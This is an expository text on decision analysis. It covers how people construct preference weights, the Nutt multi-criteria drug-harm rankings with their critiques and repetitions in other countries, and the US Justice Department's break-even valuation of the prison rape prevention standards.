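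A sensitivity analysis can show whether such errors matter in a given case. They would have made little difference for the Brisbane projects, where differences in cost decided the order. If changing one rating from 60 to 70 would reverse the choice, the experiments give good reason to ask for that rating again in a different way.

### Are weights discovered or constructed?

One explanation for all this is that people have definite preferences but analysts measure them badly. In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assume that each person has an underlying value function. They try to infer it from the person's choices, how long each choice takes and how long the person looks at each attribute. A slow choice suggests that two options are close in value, and a long look suggests that an attribute matters. In an experiment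 with 30 people choosing mobile phone contracts, adding the timing and attention data improved the reconstruction of their preferences.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argue instead, as Riabacke and colleagues summarise it, that people have settled preferences on some matters but construct their preferences on others while answering. People are most likely to do this when the options are unfamiliar and their own wishes conflict. Few people have had to compare a damaged burial ground with a number of traffic deaths, so they may have no existing weight to report when asked.

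An experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1991 is often taken as evidence that people construct their weights as they choose. People chose between a job with a 20-minute commute and little social contact and one with a 60-minute commute and moderate contact. When the researchers told them that their current job was isolated but only 10 minutes away, 70 percent chose the shorter commute. When the current job was very sociable but 80 minutes away, only 33 percent did. The two jobs were the same in both cases, but people gave more weight to whatever they would lose.

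A person used to a ten-minute journey may really suffer more from an hour's commute, which would be consistent with settled preferences. This explanation is plausible for commutes, which people experience every day, but it is harder to apply to the choice between "strongly more important" on two different scales, where neither the person nor the job has changed. Predicting someone's choices successfully also does not show that the preferences existed beforehand, since the person could construct a set of weights in the first few minutes and then stick to it.

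Two studies of drugs for rare diseases loosely fit Lichtenstein and Slovic's position, which allows for both cases. Baran-Kooiker, Czech and Kooiker (2018), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs*, report that 16 members of a Catalan drug evaluation programme gave consistent weights across techniques and when retested. Dutch health economics students found a survey of pairwise comparisons difficult and answered inconsistently. The Catalan members may have had firmer views because they evaluate such drugs for a living, but the two studies also used different methods.

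The dispute affects what an analyst should do when two methods produce different weights. If people's weights exist before they are asked, each answer is an imperfect measurement, and the analyst can average them or use the method with the smaller error. If people construct their weights when asked, the average may be a number that nobody would defend. The analyst should then show the person both answers, explain what each implies and ask which they accept after thinking about it. Because the wording of the questions then influences the decision, the analyst should publish it along with the weights.

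Surveys are most prone to this problem because nobody can challenge an answer or explain a range. Pöyhönen warns that survey respondents are in much the same position as laboratory participants. This was also true of the 196 people whose comparisons informed the US lung score. Their answers are reasonable evidence that they cared about survival and children, but weak evidence for giving one attribute a weight of 25 percent instead of 20.

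*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) gives practical advice on these questions and describes twelve mistakes. One is to set trade-offs without considering the range of consequences, and another is to skip consistency checks. A check can be as simple as multiplying two answers. If the managers say that a day of recovery is worth three beds and a bed is worth $200,000, they should be willing to pay about $600,000 for a day of recovery. If they are not, at least one of the three answers has to change.

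Keeney also warns against trying to calculate the "correct" trade-off. Researchers can establish how many deaths a safety measure would prevent and look up what a government has paid to prevent deaths before, but someone still has to judge what it should pay now. On this point Keeney is close to those who think people construct their weights, although the advice holds even if they don't.

Another mistake is to set deliberately "conservative" trade-offs, for example by doubling the value of preventing a death to be on the safe side. If the money would otherwise pay for hospital care, doubling the value of preventing deaths at a waste site halves the relative value of helping hospital patients, even though it feels prudent when money is the only other attribute. Caution about uncertain facts belongs in the estimates and the sensitivity analysis, where others can see how much the analyst has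 added.

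## Ranking the harms of drugs, including those hard to measure

In June 2010, a group of British drug experts ranked 20 drugs by harm at a one-day workshop. They set the weights together, whereas most people in the weighting experiments worked alone. Alcohol came first with 72 points out of 100, ahead of heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) describes the additive model behind the ranking. Its 16 attributes include deaths and economic costs, as well as harms with no natural unit, such as lost relationships, family troubles and the decline of communities.

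David Nutt advised the British government on drugs until late 2009, when the Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, sacked him for his views on how harmful different drugs are, according to Medical Xpress' *Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (2011). Nutt then founded the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs. Its members and two outside specialists scored the drugs. His co-author Lawrence Phillips is a decision analyst who has since run similar workshops in other countries.

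### Scoring lost relationships from 0 to 100

Nine attributes cover harm to the person who takes the drug, and seven cover harm to others. On each attribute, the group gave 100 to the most harmful of the 20 drugs and reserved 0 for no harm. A drug that scored 50 was judged half as harmful as the worst one. Because zero means no harm, Nutt and colleagues treat a total of 20 as twice the harm of a total of 10. The totals for the three hospital plans can't be read as ratios in this way.

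The group scored intangibles by direct rating, the same method it used for deaths. Khat, a leaf that people chew as a stimulant, got 40 for loss of relationships, which the group defined in a single line about how far users lose contact with family and friends. Unlike the US Department of Energy's scale for historical sites, the drug scales had descriptions only for their two ends, so no outsider could show that khat deserved 30 instead. Peter Cohen, a former director of a drug research centre in Amsterdam, doubts that such rankings can be valid. In *The concept of ‘drug harms’*, he argues that experts would first need a quantified definition of harm.

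Leaving out lost relationships would have given every drug a zero for them, which is surely further from the truth. A workshop also offers some protection against careless numbers. Nutt and colleagues report that scores often changed as members shared their experience, and that the group checked all the scores on an attribute for obvious discrepancies. But the group recorded only the agreed number, so readers cannot tell a unanimous score from a compromise. The group also had to agree on 320 scores and 16 weights in a day. Eight hours would have allowed 90 seconds per score if they had spent no time on the weights.

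Some harms count more than once. The definition of economic cost includes police, prisons and crime, although crime is also a separate attribute. Losing touch with one's family counts as a harm to the user and can count again as family adversity.

### Weighing deaths against costs

The group set the weights by swing weighting, where a swing is the change on one attribute from no harm to the harm of the worst drug. The attributes were grouped into five clusters, one of which was physical harm to users. The group rated the swings within each cluster, then compared the top swings of different clusters, and finally compared the top swing for users with the top swing for others. At each comparison, the facilitator asked two questions: how big is the difference in harm, and "how much do you care about ..."

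Nutt and colleagues describe one of these comparisons in detail, but the description contradicts itself. The group gave 100 to drug-related mortality, which covers lives shortened by causes such as lung cancer, HIV and road accidents. It gave 80 to drug-specific mortality, which measures how close a normal dose is to a lethal one. Nutt and colleagues then write that the computer multiplied the scores for drug-related mortality by 0.8. But the final weights are 6.4 percent for drug-related mortality and 5.1 percent for drug-specific mortality, so the computer must have scaled down drug-specific mortality instead.

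In the same way, dividing each weight by the largest in its cluster recovers the group's other ratings, listed below, most of which are round numbers.

| Cluster | Attribute | Implied rating in cluster | Final weight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, physical | Drug-related mortality | 100 | 6.4 |
| | Drug-specific mortality | 80 | 5.1 |
| | Drug-specific damage to health | 64 | 4.1 |
| | Drug-related damage to health | 64 | 4.1 |
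| Users, psychological | Dependence | 100 | 5.7 |
| | Drug-specific mental impairment | 100 | 5.7 |
| | Drug-related mental impairment | 100 | 5.7 |
| Users, social | Loss of income, housing or job | 100 | 4.5 |
| | Loss of relationships | 100 | 4.5 |
| Others, physical and psychological | Injury | 100 | 11.5 |
| Others, social | Economic cost | 100 | 12.8 |
| | Crime | 80 | 10.2 |
| | Family adversities | 70 | 8.9 |
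| | Environmental damage | 30 | 3.8 |
| | International damage | 30 | 3.8 |
| | Damage to community | 25 | 3.2 |

Khat's score of 40 for loss of relationships therefore adds 0.40 × 4.5, or 1.8 points, to its total of 9. If the group had settled on 20, khat's total would have fallen by a tenth. The same change would hardly affect alcohol's total.

The weights also show the result of the last comparison, between harm to users and harm to others. Drug-related mortality has half the weight of economic cost, so the group must have rated it at about 50 against 100. The group therefore judged that the lives shortened by the worst drug for mortality mattered half as much as the economic cost of the costliest drug.

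Alcohol ranks first largely because of that answer. The table splits each drug's total into points for the two kinds of harm.

| Drug | Harm to users (out of 46) | Harm to others (out of 54) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |
| Methamphetamine | 32 | 1 | 33 |

If each kind of harm had its own scale from 0 to 100, alcohol would score 57 for users and 85 for others, and crack 80 and 31. With a weight of w on harm to others, the two drugs tie when

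57(1 − w) + 85w = 80(1 − w) + 31w,

which makes w about 0.3, compared with the group's 0.54. To get there, the group would have had to rate drug-related mortality at roughly 135 instead of 50. That is a large change, but somebody who thinks shortened lives matter a third more than economic costs is hardly an eccentric, and such a person would put crack level with alcohol.

### What changed from 2007, and what death statistics can check

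Nutt had published an earlier ranking with other colleagues in 2007. Experts rated each drug from 0 (no risk) to 3 (extreme risk) on nine attributes, three each for physical harm, dependence and social harm, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Heroin ranked first and alcohol fifth. Critics objected to the choice of attributes and to the equal weights. Across the 15 drugs in both studies, the correlation between the old and new totals is 0.70.

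The totals were also more spread out in 2010, when the highest was about 14 times the lowest, compared with about three times in 2007. Scorers who judge one drug to be 20 times as harmful as another can record this with scores of 100 and 5, but not on a four-point scale.

Nutt and colleagues checked some of the scores against published data. Toxicologists had estimated the ratio of a lethal dose to a usual one for 12 drugs, and the logarithm of that ratio correlated at 0.66 with the group's scores for drug-specific mortality. For five drugs, they also had British death statistics from 2003 to 2007, which gave correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 under two ways of counting.

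Those last figures are weaker evidence than they look. With only five drugs, if heroin lies far above the other four on both measures, the correlation will be close to 1 almost regardless of how the other four compare. The experts may also have known the statistics when they chose their scores. Both checks cover only one attribute, which carries 5.1 percent of the weight. Death records can't be used to check a score such as khat's 40 for lost relationships, and no statistics can check the weights.

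### Adding one user's harm to a whole country's

Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011) criticized the model most thoroughly, in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*. They first object that it mixes units. The group scored harm to users for one person taking the drug, but most harms to others for the whole country, which depend on how many people use the drug. The total therefore measures neither the harm a drug does to each user nor the harm it does to society.

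Caulkins and colleagues compare tobacco, which has a total of 26, with GHB, a sedative used as a party drug, which has 19. The group that scored the drugs judged them about equally harmful to each user, at 37 out of 100, which adds 0.46 × 37, or 17 points, to each total. The totals differ only because of harm to others, scored at 17 out of 100 for tobacco and 2 for GHB. Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and 50,000 GHB users. If the harm per user is equal, smokers as a group suffer 170 times as much harm as GHB users, but the totals barely reflect this difference.

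The mixture also undermines the weights, because the group compared one user's shortened life with a cost to a whole country. Taken literally, the group's answer makes one such life worth half the national cost of a drug. The group cannot have meant that, and the paper does not explain the intended meaning.

This objection is correct, but an analyst can fix the fault without giving up the model. In *The Australian drug harms ranking study*, Bonomo, Norman and colleagues (2019) first scored harm to an average user, as in Britain. For a second analysis, they multiplied each score for harm to users by the number of people who take the drug, rescaled the results from 0 to 100, and adjusted the weights for the new ranges. Alcohol stayed first, but cigarettes rose from fifth to second.

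### Addictive water and unappealing arsenic

The second technical objection is that dependence and damage interact, so preferential independence fails. Caulkins and colleagues imagine a harmless substance that people crave, like water, and a deadly one that nobody wants, like arsenic. Neither is much of a problem for drug policy, but a substance that is both craved and deadly can be a disaster.

The additive model cannot express this. Under the British weights, the harmless craving would score 5.7, about the same as magic mushrooms. A poison with maximum scores for drug-specific mortality and damage would score 9.2, about the same as ecstasy. A drug with both properties would score 14.9, the sum of the two, whereas the critics think the combination is much worse than that. Problems also interact in the Health Utilities Index, but there a combination counts for less than the sum of its parts.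 Caulkins and colleagues accept that a more complex formula could help, but expect it to be harder for experts to fill in and for politicians to understand.

How serious the problem is depends on what the experts were scoring. If they scored the damage that typical users suffer, arsenic would score close to zero, since nobody takes it for pleasure, and heroin's damage score would already include the effects of years of compulsive use. Dependence would then need only enough weight to cover the harm of being addicted in itself, and adding the scores would be reasonable. This defence fails for drug-specific mortality, because the group defined it by the lethal dose, which doesn't depend on how many people take the drug or how often.

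### Whose values, and which decision

Even when the scores are good, the weights depend on the values of the people who set them. Caulkins and colleagues object that the public cannot delegate this to scientists without knowing whether scientists share its values. Toxicologists and psychiatrists, for example, have no special authority on how to weigh shortened lives against economic costs. The model also counts only harms. Alcohol is legal partly because people value the pleasure of drinking, and whether to count the pleasures of other drugs is also a question of values.

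There is limited evidence on whether other judges would rank the drugs differently. A German study, *Differences between users’ and addiction medicine experts’ harm and benefit assessments*, found that both drug users and addiction doctors put heroin, cocaine and amphetamines among the most harmful drugs. The two groups differed more when benefits were also considered. The users classed no substance as having strong harms and few benefits.

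A deeper objection is that governments choose between policies, such as banning cocaine or not banning it, rather than between drugs such as cocaine and amphetamine. They need to know how much a change in the law would change the harm. Caulkins and colleagues remark that alcohol's score would settle which drug to pick if a genie offered to make one drug's harms vanish. Prohibition does not eliminate a drug's harms, and it causes others, such as gang violence.

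Several of the attributes depend on the law as much as on the drug. Methamphetamine pollutes the surroundings when people make it in primitive laboratories, which they would not need if it were legal. GHB scores 2 for harm to others partly because few people take it, and more might do so if a government legalised it because of that score. Decisions about different drugs also affect one another. A rule that banned drugs scoring above any threshold between 27 and 54 would ban crack but allow powder cocaine, from which anyone can easily make crack.

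Nutt and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.04 between their total harm scores and the legal classes of drugs in Britain. This does not show that the classes are wrong, since a drug may do great harm because it is legal and popular, and an effective ban may keep the harm from another drug low.

### A table with no total

Nutt replied to his critics in the journal *Addiction*. As Medical Xpress reports, he conceded that the model was imperfect but called it "good enough to be useful". His main argument was that the law already puts each drug at a single point on a scale, so politicians make this kind of judgement whether or not scientists help them. The Canadian researchers Benedikt Fischer and Perry Kendall supported him, arguing that governments were ignoring the evidence altogether and that even a flawed scale would be a great improvement.

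Caulkins and colleagues would rather give policymakers a table of harms with no total. It would have a column for each kind of harm and at least two rows for each drug, one under the present law and one under a proposed change. For example, one row could cover street heroin and the next heroin on prescription. The table would show that heroin kills many people by overdose but does little damage to organs, while tobacco kills few by overdose but hundreds of thousands through cancer and heart disease.

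The second row for each drug is the best part of this proposal, and it answers Nutt's argument. A legal class is a single point, but assigning a drug to one is a decision that a measurement of the drug's present harm cannot settle. The case against a total is weaker. Twenty drugs with 16 attributes and two rows each would fill 640 cells, and a minister who reads them and picks a policy has weighed the columns somehow. Unless the weights are stated, nobody else can see how the minister did this or check whether a small change in the weights would alter the choice.

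The two proposals are compatible. Rows that describe policies are options to choose between, like the three hospital plans, so an additive model can compare them if the attributes are suitable. Policymakers could see the full table, the experts' weights and how the results change when they substitute their own. Filling in the second rows would be the hard part, because experts would have to predict how many people would take a drug under a law that does not yet exist.

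### Adding spirits, prisons and the number of users

Panels in other countries have since repeated the British exercise with changes. The New Zealand panel of 23 experts, which also ranked alcohol as the most harmful drug, added two intangible harms to reflect a Māori view of the world: spiritual harm to the user and harm passed between generations. Crossin, in *A drug harms ranking study for Aotearoa New Zealand*, explains that the researchers had meant to use these only in a separate study of harm to Māori, but the panel found them valuable for the whole population.

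Adding such attributes makes a model better reflect what people care about, though the experiments on splitting suggest that it can also shift weight towards whatever has gained an attribute. Another weakness of direct rating is that raters can easily give a low score to an intangible harm that none of them has seen. Crossin reports that the panel knew how deadly fentanyl is but had very little local data on it, so the damage it does to communities may have been less prominent in their minds.

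In the US study led by Broman (2026), 17 experts met in July 2024 and scored 19 drugs. They added criteria for withdrawal and for legal consequences, which included prison, criminal records and stigma. This at least separates some of the harm done by the law from that done by the drug. Fentanyl came first with 90, followed by methamphetamine with 84, crack with 83 and heroin with 82. Alcohol was fifth with 73, almost the same total as in Britain. The similarity means little, because a score of 100 refers to the worst drug on each list, and the British list did not include fentanyl.

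Crépault, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *Drug harms in Canada*, addressed the complaint about mixed units. Their 20 experts, who met in November 2024, took the number of users into account on every attribute, relying mostly on national surveys for those numbers. They also dropped the attribute for damage to the community, which they considered redundant. Alcohol scored 79, tobacco 45, nonprescription opioids (mainly fentanyl) 33, and methamphetamine 19.

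Phillips ran both North American workshops, four months apart, but fentanyl scored 90 in the US and the closest Canadian category scored 33. Methamphetamine scored 84 in the US and 19 in Canada. The drug markets differ, but probably not by that much. Broman reports that the US panel, in discussion, also took the number of users into account. When some members wanted to score the number of users separately, Phillips told them that earlier panels had combined it with harm per user. But the British and Australian papers both describe harm to users as harm to one person. Tobacco scored only 35 in the US study, less than prescription opioids, which suggests that the panel's scores still mostly reflected harm per user.

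### When the same people run the panels

Broman reports that the US totals correlate with those of earlier panels at 0.72 to 0.89. Broman takes this as evidence that the findings are valid, since they now rest on the judgement of more than 100 experts. This agreement would be strong support if the panels were independent. But Näslund, Ott and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT*, point out that one senior author took part in all five studies they reviewed, from the 2007 ranking to New Zealand's, which probably made the results more consistent. *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies* notes that most panels also started from the same list of attributes.

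| Panel | Published | Harm to users | Most harmful drugs | Nutt or Phillips involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 2010 | Per user | Alcohol 72, heroin 55, crack 54 | Both |
| EU | 2015 | Per user | Alcohol 72, heroin 55, crack 50 | Both |
| Australia | 2019 | Per user | Alcohol 77, crystal methamphetamine 66 | Nutt |
| New Zealand | 2023 | Per typical user | Alcohol, methamphetamine, synthetic cannabinoids | Nutt |
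| US | 2025–26 | Per user and numbers, by discussion | Fentanyl 90, methamphetamine 84, crack 83 | Phillips |
| Canada | 2026 | Whole population | Alcohol 79, tobacco 45, nonprescription opioids 33 | Both |

The European panel's totals have a correlation of 0.99 with the British ones, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears because the panel seems to have used the British scores as a starting point. Forty experts from 21 countries scored the same 20 drugs on the same 16 attributes, with Nutt and Phillips guiding them through the method. Of their 320 scores, 293 are identical to the British scores, including all 80 on the four attributes for physical harm. Some scores would match anyway, because the worst drug always gets 100 and many drugs get 0, but two groups working independently on a 100-point scale would be unlikely to agree exactly nine times in ten. The researchers reported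 that they had not briefed the experts on the British scores beforehand, though two of the experts had attended the British workshop.

The European weights look like fresh judgements. The British group gave crime slightly more weight than family adversities, while the Europeans gave family adversities four times as much weight as crime. The totals barely changed, so the ranking is fairly robust to that disagreement.

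A standard formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of extra panels. If the errors of n panels have a correlation of ρ with one another, together they are worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent panels. With five panels and a correlation of 0.8, an invented figure, the answer is 1.2. Adding more experts to each panel would not help if the shared error came from the list of attributes or the way the facilitator explained them.

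The same caution applies when a language model agrees with the panels. Näslund and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 rate 28 substances and found that its ratings matched the panels' more closely than those of 110 Swedish medical students did. They suggest that the model may have drawn on published expert assessments, including the panels' own, and do not treat the match as evidence that its ratings are valid.

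Better evidence comes from Germany, where neither Nutt nor Phillips was an author. Bonnet, Specka and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics*, sent questionnaires to addiction doctors instead of holding a workshop. In all, 101 doctors rated the drugs on five broad attributes, and 36 doctors set the weights. Crack, methamphetamine and heroin ranked as more harmful than alcohol, which was fourth. The ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with the European one, well below 0.99. The test was not fully independent, because the five attributes were built from the British 16.

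The German result supports placing alcohol among the most harmful drugs, but not ranking it first. The doctors disagreed with the panels about the harms themselves, since the ranking hardly changed when Bonnet and colleagues substituted the European panel's weights. The doctors may have rated harm to others too low because they all worked in hospitals, where they saw patients more often than the families and neighbours who bear much of the harm from alcohol.

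The panel's six most harmful drugs come in the same order in a national Canadian study of what each drug costs in health care, lost work and criminal justice. Some agreement was to be expected, because the panel used some of the same kinds of data. The study is still a useful check, because it starts from hospital, court and employment records and is more likely to produce a different ranking than another panel under the same facilitator.

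## Valuing the prevention of prison rape in a US regulation

The drug panels scored harms such as lost relationships without putting a price on them. In 2012 the US Department of Justice had to decide whether new standards for preventing prison rape were worth their cost, so it put a price on victims' suffering, as the Department of Energy had done for deaths at nuclear waste sites. It did not price other benefits, including dignity and justice.

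Congress passed the Prison Rape Elimination Act unanimously in 2003. The act required the Attorney General to set national standards for preventing, detecting and punishing sexual abuse in places of detention that did not impose "substantial additional costs". The final rule, the Department of Justice's *National Standards to Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Prison Rape* (2012), took effect on August 20, 2012. Executive orders also require federal agencies to show that the benefits of a major rule justify its costs. The department set out its calculations for this rule in the *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012).

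The Department estimated that full compliance would cost $468.5 million a year over 15 years, or 0.6 percent of what the country spent on prisons and other detention facilities in 2008. Most of the money would pay for supervision and video monitoring, staff to coordinate the work, training, and screening prisoners for risk. Actual spending would be lower, because the standards bind only federal facilities. A state that does not comply loses 5 percent of certain federal grants, and local jails face no penalty.

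### What the public would pay

The Department valued the prevention of an assault in two ways. One was willingness to pay, the most that people would give up to obtain a benefit. Economists often use it as a common scale because it expresses very different benefits in the same unit as the costs.

The figure came from a national survey that Mark Cohen and others published in 2004. Interviewers asked people whether they would vote for a proposal that charged each household a stated amount to prevent one in ten crimes of a given type in their community. The researchers calculated from the answers that preventing a rape was worth $237,000 in 2000, or about $310,000 in 2011 dollars. For example, suppose a community has 10,000 households and 50 rapes a year. If each household would pay $120 to prevent five of those rapes, together they would pay $1.2 million, or $240,000 per rape prevented.

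The interviewers did not tell people how common rape was, so they could not know whether "one in ten" meant five rapes or fifty. Yet the calculation divides by that number. If households would have offered the same $120 to prevent fifty, the value of preventing each one would be $24,000. In the surveys about wildfowl, people offered similar amounts to save very different numbers of birds, which suggests that households might well have done the same here.

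Willingness to pay also depends on how much money people have. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, imagines that people in wheelchairs would pay $200 a year to use public toilets without help. Independent access might still improve their lives far more than paying for it would worsen anyone else's. Prisoners have very little money, so their own willingness to pay would be a poor guide to how much they suffer. The survey avoids this problem by asking the general public, but it measures what people would pay largely for the sake of others. Posner and Sunstein (2017), in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, discuss such payments, including those to prevent prison rape, as willingness to pay for moral reasons.

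Nobody had surveyed the public about rape in prison specifically. Some people may care less about prisoners, but the Department refused to lower the figure for that reason, because Congress had passed the act partly to counter that attitude. One organisation wanted the figure doubled because the government has a special duty to people it locks up. The Department agreed that prison rape has a constitutional dimension but found no evidence for any particular increase. How much extra weight a constitutional duty deserves is a question of values, so a survey could not have settled it.

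### What would compensate a victim

The other method estimates how much money would compensate a victim. The Department started from a 2007 study of Minnesota by Ted Miller and others, which added up the costs of a rape and used jury awards to value suffering. It removed costs that do not apply in prison, such as lost work, and adjusted others. For example, it doubled the cost of mental health care because prisoners are more likely to be ill already and to suffer repeated assaults. It then multiplied all the costs by three to allow for repeated assaults and by 1.15 for inflation.

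| Cost per adult victim, most serious category | Minnesota study ($) | Prison adjustment | Final value ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering and lost quality of life | 118,100 | None | 408,100 |
| Suicide and attempted suicide | 8,200 | × 1.25 | 35,400 |
| Mental health care | 1,400 | × 2 | 9,700 |
| Substance abuse | 2,300 | None | 7,900 |
| Sexually transmitted infections | 1,100 | × 2 | 7,600 |
| Punishing the offender | 2,100 | None | 7,300 |
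| Medical care | 700 | None | 2,400 |
| Other | 1,000 | Various | 2,200 |
| **Total** | | | **480,600** |

Suffering accounts for 85 percent of the total, so the result depends mainly on jury awards. It also depends heavily on the multiplier of three, without which the total would be about $160,000. The category includes anyone who suffered injury, force or threats of force, and anyone who reported three or more incidents. The Department applied the multiplier to all of them, including people who were forcibly assaulted only once.

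The Department gave the same value to sexual acts under pressure but without force, injury or frequent repetition. Its draft had valued these at only a fifth of forcible rape. The Department accepted the objections of many organisations that a prisoner who cannot get away may submit without anyone using force, and that the psychological damage can be just as great.

| Category (adult prisons and jails) | Victims in 2008 | Value per victim ($) | Total ($m) |
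|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted sexual acts with force, threats, injury or three or more incidents | 78,500 | 480,000 | 37,820 |
| Other unwanted sexual acts | 20,200 | 160,000 | 3,245 |
| Sex with staff that the prisoner called willing | 33,100 | 160,000 | 5,468 |
| Sexual touching only | 67,100 | 600 to 5,200 | 114 |
| **Total** | **198,900** | | **46,647** |

A third of the victims are in the touching category, but they account for only 0.2 percent of the value. Ending all of that abuse would have the same value as sparing about 240 people in the most serious category. The totals include a small allowance for victims under 18 in adult facilities, for whom the Department used higher values.

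Adding juvenile facilities brings the value of ending all the abuse to $51.9 billion a year. Using the survey's $310,000 instead of $480,000 for the most serious adult category lowers this total to $38.4 billion.

### Working the break-even sum

The Department had no estimate of how much abuse the standards would prevent, so it could not calculate their benefit. It turned to break-even analysis, which finds how large an unknown benefit must be for an option to be worth its cost. If C is the yearly cost, v the value of sparing one person from abuse and N the number of people spared, the rule breaks even when

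N × v = C, or N = C/v.

In jails, for example, ending all abuse would be worth $26,011 million a year, and the standards would cost $163.4 million. The cost is 0.63 percent of the value, so to break even, the standards would have to spare that share of the 109,200 people who suffer abuse in jails each year, or 686 people.

The Department did not know how common abuse was in police and court lockups or in community facilities such as halfway houses, so it divided their costs by $247,760, the average value per victim in other facilities.

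| Facilities | Yearly cost ($m) | Value of ending all abuse ($m) | Reduction needed | People to spare each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisons | 64.9 | 20,637 | 0.31% | 282 |
| Jails | 163.4 | 26,011 | 0.63% | 686 |
| Juvenile facilities | 131.9 | 5,239 | 2.52% | 266 |
| Lockups | 95.5 | Unknown | Unknown | 385 |
| Community facilities | 12.8 | Unknown | Unknown | 52 |
| **Total** | **468.5** | | | **1,671** |

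The Department repeated the calculation with both valuation methods and three estimates of how common abuse was. The highest result was 2,329 people a year.

### What the sum leaves undecided

Break-even analysis cannot show whether the standards would spare 1,671 people, but the Department thought it reasonable to expect that they would. When a state agency pointed out that no data could predict the effect, the Department replied that nobody had cited data making such a modest effect implausible. A rule's sponsor should normally have to supply the evidence, although a reduction of less than 1 percent in prisons and jails is a low threshold.

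The answer also depends on which abuse the standards prevent, and the calculation applies the same percentage reduction to every category. If the standards prevented only touching, eliminating it from adult prisons and jails would be worth $114 million, half the standards' cost there. If they prevented only the most serious abuse, they would need to spare 476 people in those facilities to justify their cost, instead of 968.

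A think tank criticized the draft on the grounds that a rule that breaks even is better than no rule, but a stricter one might be better still. A national commission had earlier recommended standards that consultants expected to cost $6.5 billion to introduce and $5.3 billion a year to run. Spread over 15 years at the Department's discount rate of 7 percent, the total comes to about $6 billion a year. At the Department's higher values, those standards would break even if they cut abuse by about 12 percent. To choose between the two sets, the Department would have needed to know how many more people the stricter one would protect. It argued instead that states might refuse to adopt costlier standards, and the act itself limited the cost.

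### Dignity and justice outside the sum

Under the executive orders, agencies may also consider values they cannot quantify, including human dignity and fairness. The Department listed many such benefits, including less fear among prisoners who would never have suffered abuse, less worry for their families, and a safer workplace for staff. The Department wrote that constitutional rights express the country's deepest commitments to dignity and equality, and that these values "stand paramount".

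The Department left dignity and equality out of its calculation, however. It mentioned the unpriced benefits afterwards, as a reason to think that the true break-even point was lower. If they were worth as much as the priced ones, the number of people the rule had to spare to break even would fall from 1,671 to about 836. The Department gave no such estimate, and did not need one because the priced benefits already seemed sufficient. If the priced benefits had fallen short, it would have had to say how large a shortfall dignity could make up.

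The Department's monetary estimate already included some of the value of dignity. The Department described the suffering that juries compensate as including "loss of dignity", and its willingness-to-pay figure also reflects what people would pay simply to know that they live in a society with less crime. Adding a separate amount for dignity would therefore count some of that value twice.

The Department listed the greater chance of holding offenders to account as a benefit without pricing it, but it did include the cost of punishing them. The sum it assigned to sparing one person the most serious category of abuse includes $7,300 saved on punishment, but nothing for the value to victims of seeing an offender punished.

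### Sunstein's defence of break-even analysis

From 2009 to 2012, Cass Sunstein, a law professor, ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. He argues that agencies should quantify what they can, then use break-even analysis for the rest. He suggests three ways to keep the break-even analysis from becoming guesswork.

An agency can look for a lower or upper bound on a benefit's value. If a rule costs $200 million and its benefits are worth at least that much, the agency doesn't need an exact figure. It can also compare the unpriced benefit with one that already has a price. US agencies value preventing a death at about $9 million, based on evidence that people will pay about $90 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying. That figure can serve as an upper limit for many lesser harms. If neither approach works, the agency should state what information is missing and under what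 conditions the rule would be justified.

Sunstein's main example is a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. On most reasonable assumptions, its priced benefits fell at least $200 million short of its costs. The Department of Transportation pointed to unpriced benefits, such as sparing parents the anguish of killing their own child, but did no formal break-even analysis. If preventing a death is valued at $9 million, the unpriced benefits would have to be worth as much as preventing at least 22 more deaths for the rule to break even. It is easier for an official to consider whether that is plausible than to weigh a list of unpriced benefits against the costs.

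Sunstein concedes that without bounds or comparisons, break-even analysis mostly identifies what is missing. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) notes that the President and his appointees still make the final decision, so the question is how far analysts can help them. Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomes break-even analysis unless it diverts attention and money from measuring the benefits. That concern applies to the prison rule. The Department priced many kinds of abuse in detail, but evidence on how much cameras or extra staff reduce abuse would have been more useful.

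### Options that no scale can rank

Another objection, which more data would not answer, is that dignity and money are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure both. The weaker of its two versions is that they have no natural unit in common. This doesn't prevent a value model from comparing them, because the weights create a common unit from people's trade-offs, as they do for days of recovery and hospital beds.

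The stronger claim is that some options cannot be ranked, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. This would be a serious problem for an additive model, which gives every option a number, because one of any two numbers is larger unless they are equal.

The best-known argument for the stronger claim is the small-improvement argument, which Joseph Raz used in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and Ruth Chang later developed. Suppose an official can fund only one of two programmes. One would spare 100 prisoners from abuse, and the other would free ten people imprisoned for crimes they did not commit.

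1. After careful thought, the official judges that neither programme is better than the other.
2. Sparing 101 prisoners would be better than sparing 100.
3. The official still does not think that sparing 101 prisoners is better than freeing the ten.
4. If the original programmes were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other, so sparing 101 would have to be better than freeing the ten.
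5. It is not, so the original programmes were not equally good, even though neither was better.

Raz concluded that such options are incommensurable. Chang argues that people can still compare them, because two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

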